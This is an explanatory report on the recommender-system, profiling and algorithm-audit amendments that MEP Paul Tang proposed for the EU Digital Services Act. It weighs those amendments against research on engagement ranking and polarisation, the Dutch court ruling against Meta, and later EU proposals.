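# Paul Tang on recommender systems, profiling and algorithmic accountability

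## Who is Paul Tang, and why does he say platform algorithms amplify harmful content?

Paul Tang is a Dutch economist and Labour politician who was a member of the European Parliament from July 2014 to July 2024. In his second term he pressed for rules on recommender systems, the software that selects and orders the posts, videos or products a user sees. He argued that platforms funded by advertising have a financial reason to promote sensational and polarising material. Much of this work concerned the Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, which sets the duties of online intermediaries and platforms.

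Article 4(4) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict a person's traits, interests or behaviour. Engagement means measurable user reactions, such as clicks, comments, shares and viewing time. Amplification is the extra reach a ranking system gives an item compared with a stated baseline, usually a feed that puts the newest posts first. That baseline itself favours accounts that post very often.

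### Tang's career and his part in the DSA

Tang worked from 1995 to 2005 at the Central Planning Bureau, the Dutch government's economic forecasting agency, and sat in the Dutch lower house from 2007 to 2010. In the European Parliament he sat on the economic affairs committee and, from 2019, was a substitute on the civil liberties committee (LIBE), which handles privacy and data protection. The *Paul Tang* page of EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, lists platform regulation among his priorities, after tax evasion, digital taxation and sustainable finance. He chaired the subcommittee on taxation from September 2020 and co-founded the Tracking-free Ads Coalition, a group of politicians, NGOs and companies that oppose advertising based on tracking people online. On 30 May 2024 he became a deputy mayor of Almere, responsible for housing, spatial development and sport.

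Parliament's records suggest that Tang had a narrower role in the DSA than negotiator, which is what some accounts call him. In 2020, before there was a bill, Parliament drew up recommendations on what the DSA should contain. The title page of *Jelentés a Bizottságnak szóló, digitális szolgáltatásokról szóló jogszabályra vonatkozó ajánlásokkal* (2020), the Hungarian edition of the report, lists Alex Agius Saliba as lead rapporteur, the member who drafts the text, and Tang as rapporteur for LIBE's opinion on it. Parliament adopted the recommendations by 571 votes to 26, with 94 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Digital Services Act* file.

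Other people held the corresponding posts on the bill itself. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish Social Democrat, led the work in the internal market committee. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member, drafted LIBE's opinion, as he recounts in *Digital Services Act DSA (Archive)*. Parltrack's *7 Shadow opinions of Paul TANG* lists Tang as a shadow rapporteur, someone who follows a text on behalf of a political group, for opinions on the Digital Markets Act and on political advertising, but not on the DSA. His amendments are therefore the best guide to what he wanted from the DSA.

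### How to read the amendments

In almost all cases, only the European Commission can propose an EU law. Parliament then sends the proposal to a lead committee, other committees give opinions, and members table amendments. The committee votes, the full Parliament settles its position, and the Council, where the national ministers sit, settles its own. Negotiators for both institutions work out a common text, which each must then adopt. The Commission published the DSA proposal on 15 December 2020, and the lead committee approved Schaldemose's report a year later by 36 votes to seven, with two abstentions, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee adopts Christel Schaldemose's draft report on DSA proposal* records. Many amendments fail or are replaced by compromises, so an amendment is evidence only of what its signatories asked for.

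Tang's amendments from 2020 are to reports in which Parliament asks the Commission to act, as there was not yet a bill to amend. He makes his argument most fully in Amendment 87 of 24 June 2020, to a report on the DSA and fundamental rights, listed on Parltrack, that the Belgian Christian Democrat Kris Peeters led.

Parliament's own documents, such as the amendments of Geese and Kolaja (2020) in *Digital Services Act*, print the signatories at the top and set the original and amended text in two columns. Parltrack, an independent database that copies Parliament's records, runs the two columns together. In Parltrack's *Activities of Paul TANG related to 2020/2018(INL)*, one line contains "speechexpression" because the amendment replaces "speech" with "expression". Another passage reads "vulnerable groupphase-out prohibition on personalised advertisements". Here the amendment replaces the draft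 opinion's request for limits on micro-targeted advertising, especially towards vulnerable groups, with a request for a gradual ban on all personalised advertising, starting with minors. A careless reader could mistake the old request for part of the new one.

To see what an amendment does, a reader has to compare it with the text it changes, which for the DSA bill is the Commission's proposal. An amendment labelled "(new)" adds text where there was no earlier wording. Parltrack's lists of Tang's amendments leave out co-signatories, so an entry shows that Tang signed a text but not that he alone wrote it.

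### The argument from advertising

In Amendment 87, listed in Parltrack's *12 Amendments of Paul TANG related to 2020/2022(INI)*, Tang expresses concern that promoting controversial content "has become the key" to business models based on targeted advertising. He argues that "sensational and polarising content maximises the screen time of users", which gives platforms more profiling data, more advertising hours and therefore more profit. He cites hate speech and disinformation as examples of the resulting behaviour.

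He returned to the subject just after the Commission published its DSA proposal. Tang, in *Biting through*, an article for a European social democratic magazine, put advertising at 99 percent of Facebook's turnover and 86 percent of Google's. The companies decide which timeline or search results people see, he wrote, and use that power to hold attention for as long as possible. The two texts together give this chain:

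1. A platform sells advertising, so it earns more when people stay longer.
2. It orders the feed to keep them there.
3. Sensational and polarising posts hold attention, so the ordering favours them.
4. Time on the platform leaves behind data, which the platform turns into profiles.
5. The profiles help it sell more advertising, and the loop starts again.

The amendment makes a stronger claim than the article. The article says the hunt for attention "opens the door" to fake news, conspiracy theories and hate speech, which could mean that platforms tolerate such content as a side effect. The amendment says controversy is central to how platforms make money. Neither text cites a study to support the claim that seeking attention leads to polarising content.

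In amendment 208, from the same date, Tang objects to platforms that lock in their users, because captive users are easier to profile. In amendment 210, also from that date, he argues that rules on which posts can earn money affect what users see and, eventually, what they upload. The effect on uploads matters for the experiments below because most of them hold the supply of posts roughly fixed.

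Tang blamed the platforms' revenue model for amplifying harmful content, so he thought the Commission's proposals were too weak. He welcomed their transparency rules but complained that "data hoarding and personalised advertising" would continue under them. His remedies included restricting or banning personalised advertising and making feeds chronological by default.

### What the ranking step looks like

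The third link is easier to judge with numbers. Ex, Van Eeden and colleagues (2026), in *Scrolling towards the ballot box*, a study for the Dutch parliament by the Rathenau Instituut, which advises it on technology, explain the usual method. The system predicts how likely a user is to react to a post in various ways, multiplies each probability by a weight the platform has chosen, and adds up the results:

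score = (weight₁ × prediction₁) + (weight₂ × prediction₂) + … + (weightₙ × predictionₙ)

A hypothetical platform weights a like at 1, a share at 2 and a reply at 10. It has three posts to rank for one user.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a share | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult aimed at a party's voters | 8% | 6% | 12% | 0.08 + 0.12 + 1.20 = 1.40 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 30% | 1% | 2% | 0.30 + 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.52 |
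| New bus timetable | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.30 |

The insult comes first, although the user is least likely to "like" it. If the timetable is the newest post and the insult the oldest, a newest-first feed would put the insult last. The difference between those positions is amplification. It can happen without anyone at the platform preferring insults, because people reply to argue with them and replies raise a post's score. But the platform chooses the weights. If it cut the weight of a reply from 10 to 1, the scores would be 0.32 for the insult, 0.34 for the photo and 0.21 for the timetable, so the photo would come first.

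In practice, too, platforms have weighted reactions very unequally. Ex and colleagues show from Twitter's published figures that in April 2023 the company gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. It also penalized predicted complaints so heavily that a one percent chance of the user reporting a tweet lowered its score more than a 25 percent chance of a reply raised it. Engagement ranking can therefore demote some harmful posts, depending on which reactions the platform counts.

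### Do divisive posts gain reach?

Tang's argument contains three claims that need separate evidence: that engagement ranking gives divisive content more reach, that the added reach changes people's attitudes, and that advertising is the cause.

The most direct test of reach is an audit of Twitter from February 2023, reported in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users and collected, for each one, the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in mixed order.

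The tweets the algorithm selected were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations (a measure of the ordinary spread in the ratings). They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. The comparison feed came from accounts the user had chosen, so a taste for following angry people cannot by itself explain the result. Participants rated the algorithm's political tweets lower than those in the newest-first feed, though they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall.

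This supports Tang's third link, at least for one platform at one moment. The sample was younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users in general. Out-group hostility is also a broader category than the hate speech and disinformation Tang had in mind, so the numbers do not apply directly to either.

Milli and colleagues also ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, so showing users what they say they want does not necessarily make their feeds less one-sided.

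European evidence is more about which political side algorithms favor than about hostility. Ex and colleagues describe a University of Potsdam study of more than 500,000 TikTok videos recommended to 78 test accounts around German elections in 2024 and 2025. Accounts with no political affiliation were most likely to receive videos from the far-right AfD. Ex and colleagues also cite Paul Bouchaud's work on posts by members of the European Parliament on X, where an apparent advantage for the right disappeared after he adjusted for users' political preferences.

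### Does the added reach change attitudes?

For some years, the main evidence suggested that feed ranking did not change users' political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with newest-first feeds. In results published in 2023, they reported that these users saw a different mix of political content and spent less time on the platforms, but they detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. This weakens the simple claim that the algorithm radicalises people and a chronological feed calms them down.

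*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to read the result more carefully. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the newest-first feed for about seven weeks. Only some participants had used the algorithm before, so the researchers could study switching it on as well as off.

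Switching the algorithmic feed off did not change people's political views, as in the Meta study, but switching it on moved an overall index of views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, new users of the algorithmic feed were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They also began following a larger number of conservative activists. Posts from those accounts still appear after a user returns to a newest-first feed, which would explain why switching the algorithm off has so little effect. The people who had previously chosen the newest-first feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

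This evidence only partly supports Tang's argument. X's ranking changed opinions, but it did not change affective polarisation, meaning dislike of the other party and its supporters. A newest-first feed may also do little for someone if the algorithm has already shaped which accounts they follow.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a different design to isolate the effect of hostile posts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, they had 1,256 X users install a browser extension for ten days in the summer of 2024. After three days without changes, the extension moved posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes down some users' feeds and added such posts to other users' feeds. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), users who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party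 than the control group did, and users who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder.

The effects are small, and the confidence interval for the warmer group begins at 0.15, close to zero. Still, they are stronger evidence than the whole-feed experiments that exposure affects attitudes. They do not show how much of that exposure X's ranking adds compared with another feed.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these trials. The researchers assigned 9,386 American desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 election. Some alternatives raised posts that showed curiosity or compassion, one also lowered insults, and another added news from credible outlets. Pooled, the alternatives reduced the gap between participants' feelings towards their own party and the other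 by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no change in well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence, and participants reported slightly fewer positive experiences online.

None of these experiments shows what happens when a ranking system changes for everyone. Politicians and publishers might then learn to write differently, which is the concern behind amendment 210. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect on polarisation in that case, but they have not measured it.

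People can also deliberately exploit ranking systems during elections. In October 2022, Tang asked the Commission about pro-Russian disinformation on Twitter and Facebook, and in February 2024 he asked about disinformation before the European elections, according to Parltrack's *37 Written questions of Paul TANG*. Ex and colleagues describe how foreign actors can coordinate fake accounts, hashtags and paid influencers to produce the engagement that the algorithm rewards. Their study strengthens the case that such ranking is open to abuse, but they did not examine whether interference changes election results, so it adds little on voters' attitudes.

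### Is advertising the cause?

Advertising gives platforms a good reason to rank by engagement. Ex and colleagues write that many large platforms switched to engagement ranking from 2016 onwards, reportedly after internal research showed that it kept users active for longer. In the Meta experiment, people with newest-first feeds spent 20 percent less time on Facebook and 10 percent less on Instagram. According to the European Parliament's *Frances Haugen to MEPs*, Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, claimed in November 2021 that the company held back from making its platforms safer because of the effect on profits.

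The first two steps of Tang's argument look sound. It is harder to show that the money depends on divisive content. Stray and colleagues cite a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues in which toxic content raised engagement. But Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones, and that demoting them made no significant difference to time spent on X. In the six-month trial, the alternative feeds cut active use by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but raised it by about 19 seconds on X. These small changes fit Tang's milder statement, that the pursuit of attention lets harmful material in, better than his claim that controversy is the key to the business.

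Owners can also have other motives. Ex and colleagues describe reports that Elon Musk had engineers boost his own posts in 2023 after a post by Joe Biden drew more engagement. If the reports are accurate, this amplification had no obvious advertising purpose.

The experiments changed feeds but not how the platforms make money, so they cannot show what a different revenue model would do. Tang's preferred remedy would also leave platforms with a reason to keep people online. A platform that may no longer use personal data to target advertisements can still sell advertising space, and it will still earn more the longer people stay.

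## What choice did Tang want users to have over profiling, and what did the law give them?

Tang asked for feeds that work without profiling unless the user turns it on, a right to use another company's recommender system, and a ban on using personal data for advertising. Under the final DSA, users of the largest platforms can switch to a feed without profiling, but it is not the default. The law bans advertising based on profiling on platforms only if the profiling uses sensitive data or the platform knows that the user is a minor.

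### Four ways to limit profiling

With a non-profiling option, profiling stays on until the user turns it off, whereas a non-profiling default keeps it off until the user turns it on. A choice of recommender systems lets another company or a non-profit order the posts on a platform such as Facebook, though that provider may also profile people. A ban on profiling takes the decision away from users, including those who like personalisation.

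| Design | What a user gets without doing anything | Tang's DSA amendments | Final DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profiling option | Profiling | 712 and 530 (already in the Commission's proposal) | Article 38, for very large platforms |
| Non-profiling default | No profiling | 719 | Not included |
| Choice of recommender systems | Depends on the default | 721 and 723; 532 and 533 | Not included |
| Ban on profiling | No profiling, and no way to turn it on | For advertising only: 295, 381, 430, 581, 746 and 1019 | Articles 26(3) and 28(2), for sensitive data and known minors |

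### What Tang asked for in feeds

Article 29 of the Commission's proposal covered recommender systems, but only those of very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms would have to publish the main parameters of their systems and any options for changing them, "including at least one option which is not based on profiling", and let users change their choice at any time.

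The Commission had already proposed the non-profiling option, although Luca Bertuzzi's report for Euractiv, quoted in *The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems*, presents it as a revision made in Parliament. The Commission's text listed the option among those that platforms "may have made available", so a platform could have argued that it did not have to offer one. Article 38 of the final law clearly requires very large platforms to provide a non-profiling option for each of their recommender systems.

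Parltrack's *99 Amendments of Paul TANG related to 2020/0361(COD)* lists Tang's changes to Article 29, some of which he tabled in both the civil liberties (LIBE) and economic affairs committees. Amendments 712 and 530 appear there with the same wording as the Commission's text, so they must have deleted words, because Parltrack does not mark deletions. Amendment 712 probably deleted "very large", since the related amendment 719 refers to "online platforms" in general.

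Amendment 714, which he tabled only in LIBE, set out what platforms would have to disclose:

- the criteria the system uses
- how the platform weights them against each other
- the goals for which it has optimised the system
- the part that users' own behaviour plays in the results

The invented platform in the earlier ranking example would have had to tell users that a reply counts ten times as much as a like and, if it tuned the feed to keep people online, that it did so. Tang had made a similar request in June 2020. Amendment 430 in Parltrack's *6 Amendments of Paul TANG related to 2020/2019(INL)* (2020) would have had platforms explain their criteria for curating content and the objectives of any algorithms.

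The parliamentary text that Bertuzzi describes contained all four items, but they may not have come from Tang. Several members had tabled similar lists, and the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, had drafted amendments and lobbied for them, as it recounts in *Can the EU Digital Services Act contest the power of Big Tech's algorithms?* (2021). Article 27 of the final law covers all online platforms except those run by the smallest firms, but it requires less detail than the parliamentary text. Platforms must give the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, but they do not have to publish the weights or the system's goal.

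Tang's Amendment 719 would have required platforms to make sure that "the option that is activated by default is not based on profiling". He tabled this in LIBE but not in the economic committee. According to Panoptykon Foundation, LIBE's opinion of July 2021 supported default protection from profiling in both feeds and advertising. Schaldemose, the bill's lead rapporteur, also wanted personalised ranking off by default. Bertuzzi reports that her plan "did not fly", and the final law contains no such rule.

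### Recommender systems from other companies

The third-party idea goes back to Tang's amendment 208 of June 2020. He suggested countering lock-in with application programming interfaces, or APIs, which let one company's software work with another's. Users could then connect to other platforms, use outside rules for moderating content and choose "between different kinds of recommendation systems", according to Parltrack.

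A year later he proposed making this a duty. Under amendments 721 and 532, very large platforms would have had to offer users recommender systems from other providers as well as their own. Amendments 723 and 533 would have let a platform restrict an outside provider only temporarily, for demonstrable abuse or an urgent technical problem such as a serious security flaw. Parltrack does not list amendments 722 and 531 under his name.

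Tang's proposal would have given outside providers access to the same operating system, hardware and software features as the platform's own recommender system. But a recommender also needs the posts, and perhaps data on who reacted to them. Tang did not specify which of that data the platform would have to share, or who would be responsible for a leak. His separate amendments on interoperability, 548 and 1809, would have opened platforms' main functions to other platforms, and 1809 would also have required security for personal data.

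Panoptykon Foundation supported third-party recommenders because they could favour more valuable content over whatever holds attention, and because new companies could compete to provide them. The Commission's proposal did not require platforms to allow them, and neither does the final DSA.

### No profiling does not mean no engagement ranking

A platform can rank posts by engagement without knowing anything about the reader, by using the average reactions of everyone who has seen a post instead of predicting how that reader will react.

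Suppose 5 percent of all viewers like the insult from the earlier example, 4 percent share it and 9 percent reply. With the same weights (1, 2 and 10), it scores 0.05 + 0.08 + 0.90 = 1.03. If 4 percent like the bus timetable, 2 percent share it and 1 percent reply, it scores 0.18. The holiday photo means little to strangers, so only 2 percent like it, nobody shares it and 0.1 percent reply, which gives it a score of 0.03.

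The insult is still first, and the friend's photo has dropped from second to last. This feed would satisfy both Article 38 and Tang's amendment 719. Tang had called elsewhere for chronological feeds by default, which would deal with the problem, but amendment 719 did not require them. Amendment 234, to the bill's introductory recitals, went further on data. It called for options that do not combine people's personal data across devices or online services, but it would not have stopped a platform from ranking by popularity either.

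### A ban for advertising

Tang wanted a gradual ban on personalised advertising, starting with minors, rather than a switch for users. In June 2020 the legal affairs committee was working on a text that favoured advertising without "extensive" tracking of users. His amendment 160 changed "extensive" to "any", and amendment 162 was another version of his call for a ban, as Parltrack records.

Nineteen members of the European Parliament founded the Tracking-free Ads Coalition in late January 2021. They came from Tang's own Socialists and Democrats, the liberal Renew Europe, the Greens and The Left. More than 25 NGOs, academics and companies supported them, according to the coalition's *Broad support for strictly regulating tracking ads*. In it, Tang said, "Let's bring an end to personal data driven advertising."

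Tang signed versions of the ban in four committees. The broadest, amendment 295, would have applied to information society services, which include most websites and apps. It would have barred them from using personal data to decide who sees an advertisement, but still allowed them to use context, such as keywords, the device's language or the user's region. Amendment 465 gives the example of a car advertisement on a website about cars. Two versions were meant to close loopholes. Amendment 746 would have prohibited storing the contextual data, and amendment 1019 would have denied advertisers access to revealing information that a provider had obtained legitimately.

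Amendment 461, also listed by Parltrack, adds an economic argument. The largest platforms gain an advantage by combining huge amounts of data, which pushes smaller ones to collect more too. On this view, a ban would help small and privacy-friendly companies compete, though the amendment doesn't estimate how much.

The Commission had proposed that platforms disclose who pays for an advertisement and how they target it, but it had not proposed limits on profiling. Panoptykon Foundation supported a ban but doubted it could win a majority. As a compromise, it suggested allowing personalisation only if it used data that users had knowingly provided. In January 2022 Parliament settled for restrictions on the use of minors' data and sensitive data, and the final law has the same two limits. Article 28(2) bans profiled advertising to people the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors.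 Article 26(3) bans advertising based on profiling with sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or political opinions.

The law included only the first stage of Tang's gradual ban, the one for minors. Its rule on sensitive data is also weaker than it looks, because an algorithm can often infer the same trait from harmless data. The pages someone likes can indicate political opinions, and if the platform removes one such clue, the algorithm may use another. Panoptykon Foundation raised this objection in 2021. Tang's ban would have avoided it by covering all personal data.

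### The industry's case for personalisation

The technology industry objected strongly to a non-profiling default. The trade association CCIA published the Disruptive Competition Project's *How The Digital Services Act Could Change What Europeans See Online* while Parliament was preparing its vote. The paper compares a recommender system to a librarian in a massive library. It argues that people want relevant content and that some popular platforms are "nothing but personalised recommender systems". Turning personalisation off by default, it claims, would be expensive and would make those platforms useless.

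The association also argued that recommender systems demote spam and divisive posts, and that without them children might see unsuitable material. It said that data protection law already lets people refuse to have their data processed, and that too much disclosure could expose trade secrets or help people manipulate the systems.

Some of this is right. Users in the Twitter audit did slightly prefer the algorithm's selection, and a video app whose users follow few accounts has little to show them in date order. But the personalised feed would be off only by default, so anyone who wanted it could turn it back on. A platform can also remove spam by checking the post and the sender, without profiling the reader. The worry about children is harder to dismiss, since the platform needs to know which users are children. But it can use an age setting for that, without predicting what each child will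 click on.

Panoptykon Foundation argued that users should be able to "do nothing and still be protected". Those who wanted a personalised feed could name subjects they cared about, and the platform would not infer their interests from their behaviour. This answers the objection that protecting users by default would end personalisation, though a feed built on stated interests may be less accurate.

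### Can users find the option and keep it?

Szymielewicz, a member of Panoptykon, writes in *Reclaiming the Algorithm* that all the very large platforms now have alternative feeds, but few people choose them. The feeds are usually chronological or show what is trending, so they are either irrelevant or poor. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, an American research centre she cites, found most of them hard to reach and poorly understood. Many people who try one switch back to their previous feed.

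Platforms can cite the low use of the alternative feed as proof that users prefer engagement ranking, but use may also be low because the switch is hidden or the alternative is badly made. Szymielewicz gives no figures for how many people use each feed, so it is hard to tell how much each reason matters.

On 2 October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam ruled against Meta in a case that Bits of Freedom, a digital rights organisation, had brought over Facebook and Instagram (Fabbri, 2026, *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*). The options for a feed without profiling were hard to find, and the apps returned to the profiled feed when a user closed them or moved to another section. The organisation argued that people who chose the chronological home page also lost access to important functions.

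Article 27(3) requires an accessible way to select and change the preferred option, but does not expressly require the platform to remember the choice. The court read that duty into it, reasoning that a user who moves from the home page to the video section has not decided to accept profiling again. It found that making people choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue" and breaches Article 25, which prohibits manipulative interface design. In amendment 1132, Tang had asked for a similar rule barring providers from using interface design to impair consumers' ability to make an informed decision.

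Meta had two weeks to comply, because national elections were due on 29 October. It argued that any order should end after the elections and that it needed six to twelve months to make the changes. Fabbri points out that together these arguments amount to not complying at all. After an extension to 31 December, Meta changed the apps on 6 January 2026, though about 4 percent of users would have to wait until mid-March because of technical problems.

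Meta appealed, but the day before the hearing it dropped all its objections except procedural ones, chiefly over whether the case was urgent. On 10 March 2026 the appeal court upheld the ruling and doubled the maximum penalty to 10 million euros. The order covers only users in the Netherlands, although courts elsewhere can refer to it. It gives those users a lasting option to avoid the profiled feed, but Tang wanted profiling to be off by default, and someone who never changes the setting still gets the profiled feed.

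### What the Commission has done

The Commission is the main enforcer of the DSA against very large platforms, and Meta argued that the matter belonged with regulators. But when the court ruled, the Commission had not issued an official interpretation of Article 27(3). Fabbri thinks political pressure from the United States is not enough to explain this, since the EU had already fined American companies under another law. He thinks a lack of technical knowledge is also a plausible explanation. In August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research on how users interact with recommender systems.

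The Commission's recent action has centred on children and addictive design. In early 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breached the DSA, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the recommender system. In April it made a preliminary finding against Meta over children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) covers both cases. These findings are not final decisions, and neither concerns the switch to a non-profiling feed.

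### New rules for minors and for advertising

Schaldemose returned to recommender systems in 2025 with a report on protecting minors. The internal market committee approved it in October by 32 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The report called for a ban on engagement-based recommendations for minors and an end to recommending content to them based on profiling (European Parliament, *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*). The full Parliament adopted its resolution on 26 November (European Parliament, *Protection of minors online*, 2025). The resolution does not bind platforms or the Commission.

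The Commission proposed an EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* that recommender systems would have to stop using implicit engagement signals for minors. These signals come from behaviour the platform observes, such as how long someone watches a video, rather than from what the person says they want. Galissaire explains that the rules would apply unless the platform has established that a user is over 18. Many adults could therefore get a protected feed until they prove their age. This resembles Tang's default, except that only adults could leave it. Parliament and the Council still have to consider the proposal.

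On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that would cover online and offline trade. *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, explains that Article 12 would extend the DSA's two limits on profiled advertising to businesses that are not online platforms. Article 12 would not ban profiled advertising in general. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not contain one.

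Another part of the proposal comes closer to Tang's complaint about screen time. According to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), it would make clear that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that consumer law protects from unfair influence. A company might then be held responsible for a design that keeps people scrolling, even if they buy nothing. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on the proposal. In its *Digital Fairness Act*, Tang's former group, the S&D, called in October for restrictions on designs that maximise engagement, and one of its members said that protecting minors alone was not enough.

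### The Dutch plan to ban some algorithms

The Dutch coalition agreement of 30 January 2026 uses stronger language. In it, D66, VVD and CDA promised to seek an EU ban on "addictive, polarising and anti-democratic algorithms", without defining them. The Rathenau Instituut's *Niet verbieden, maar aanpassen* ("Don't ban, adapt") considers what such a ban might target. A ban on polarising content would run into freedom of expression, which protects speech that offends, shocks or disturbs. If the ban targeted effects on users, someone would have to show that a particular ranking caused them, and the platforms hold most of the data needed to do so.

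The institute prefers requirements for how recommender systems work, but notes that the alternatives to engagement ranking also have drawbacks. It recommends that the Netherlands press for interoperability between social media, so that other companies can offer recommender systems on existing platforms. It also suggests requiring platforms to provide several types of recommender system themselves. It saw the Digital Fairness Act, then still in preparation, as an opportunity to introduce both measures. The interoperability measure is close to what Tang proposed in amendments 721 and 532.

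## Who did Tang want to inspect the algorithms, and what would they be allowed to see?

Tang wanted platforms to assess their own algorithms, auditors approved by a public body to check them, and researchers to get data they could search. Auditors would have seen everything relevant, including trade secrets. The Commission's original bill included yearly audits and access for researchers, so most of his amendments tightened checks it already contained. Under the final DSA, platforms still choose their own auditors and can reject the auditors' recommendations if they explain why.

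### The comparison with finance

In amendment 97 of June 2020, listed by Parltrack, Tang asked for algorithms that companies could explain, and for penalties if they failed to explain them. He also wanted "specific stress tests" and independent audits every year, "in analogy with the financial sector". The audits would check a company's data policy, algorithms and internal controls against "specified criteria", but he did not say what these should be.

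A financial auditor checks whether a company's accounts fairly present its finances under an accounting standard. The auditor compares a sample of entries with invoices and bank statements, decides whether any errors are large enough to mislead investors, and gives an opinion. In a bank stress test, supervisors estimate how much a bank would lose in a shock such as a recession. If the bank's capital would fall from 12 to 7 percent of its risk-weighted assets, they can compare the 7 percent with the legal requirement.

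Some of this works for ranking systems. An auditor can check whether a platform uses the weights it has disclosed. A stress test could simulate a wave of fake accounts before an election and measure how far the system spreads their posts. Suppose the posts reach 30,000 people, compared with 10,000 in a newest-first feed. The ranking has tripled their reach, but there is no agreed limit to compare that with. The auditor also can't tell from the number how much harm the posts did.

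The Commission later used the language of finance in its rules for DSA audits, which require "a reasonable level of assurance" (European Commission, 2024). This means high but not absolute confidence that the auditor has not missed any misstatements. That standard suits factual questions, such as whether every feed has a non-profiling option, but is less useful for judging whether a platform has done enough to protect an election.

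### What Tang added to the Commission's plan

| Step | Commission's proposal | Tang's amendment | Final DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Yearly assessment of systemic risks | 1804: separate assessment of algorithms, reported to the Commission | Article 34: yearly assessment of systemic risks |
| Choice of auditor | Platform chooses | 689: only auditors vetted by the Board | Article 37: platform chooses |
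| Trade secrets | Auditors keep them confidential | 228: no reason to refuse auditors access | Article 37: confidentiality must not impair the audit |
| Gaps in the audit | No specific duty to explain them | 697: auditor explains them | Article 37: auditor explains them |
| Critical audit | Platform considers the advice or explains why not | 704: platform applies the advice if there is evidence of wrongdoing | Article 37: same as the proposal |
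| Researchers' tools | Databases or software interfaces | 1759: search by several criteria | Article 40: suitable interfaces named in the request |
| Rules for researchers | No deadline | 1771: within a year of the DSA's entry into force | Article 40: no deadline |

The final law closely resembles amendment 697, but that does not show that Tang's amendment caused the change, because other members were working on the same articles and negotiators rewrote them.

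### Platforms assessing themselves

Amendment 1804, which Parltrack lists under the internal market committee, would have made very large platforms assess whether each algorithm they used for automated decisions complied with EU law, how it affected fundamental rights and society, and whether its safeguards were adequate. The Commission would have received the findings and could have demanded more information within two weeks.

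Most of the wording of amendment 1804, which Tang signed, matches an amendment in lead rapporteur Schaldemose's draft report of May 2021, published by the European Parliament. But Schaldemose wanted the Commission to assess the algorithms, so that the approach would be "harmonised and neutral", and to "take appropriate measures" if it found a breach. Amendment 1804 was weaker on this point, because the Commission would only "recommend" measures, and only if the platform had not already corrected the problem. A platform that found harm to fundamental rights or society would not have had to fix it on that ground alone.

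A platform's engineers know its system best, which is a good reason to start with them, but they also have a reason to play down problems that would be expensive to fix. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* reports that civil society groups found too little in the first assessments about how recommendation algorithms and other design features affect risks. The campaign groups Liberties and EPD call recommender systems the "least assessable" part of the reports. They found no amplification rates or comparisons with what would have happened under a different system. Without those figures, an outsider cannot tell whether a change to the ranking worked.

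The Commission can inspect platforms' premises under Article 69 and order access to their databases and algorithms, with explanations, under Article 72, so it does not have to rely on what they report. The European Parliament's *Internal Market Committee endorses agreement on Digital Services Act* describes both powers. They were in the Commission's original proposal, so they did not come from Tang. Under Article 40(3), platforms must also explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their recommender systems if the Commission or the responsible national regulator asks.

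### Who chooses and pays the auditors

The Board in amendment 689 is the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators. If the Board had to approve auditors, a platform could not simply hire the most lenient firm. This part of Tang's plan is closest to financial auditing, where public authorities approve the auditors of company accounts.

Schaldemose and Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian member of Tang's group, went further. In amendments published by the European Parliament, they asked the Board to publish a list of vetted auditors and guidelines for their work. Auditors would have sent their reports to the Board and the platform at the same time, and the Board could have suggested sanctions.

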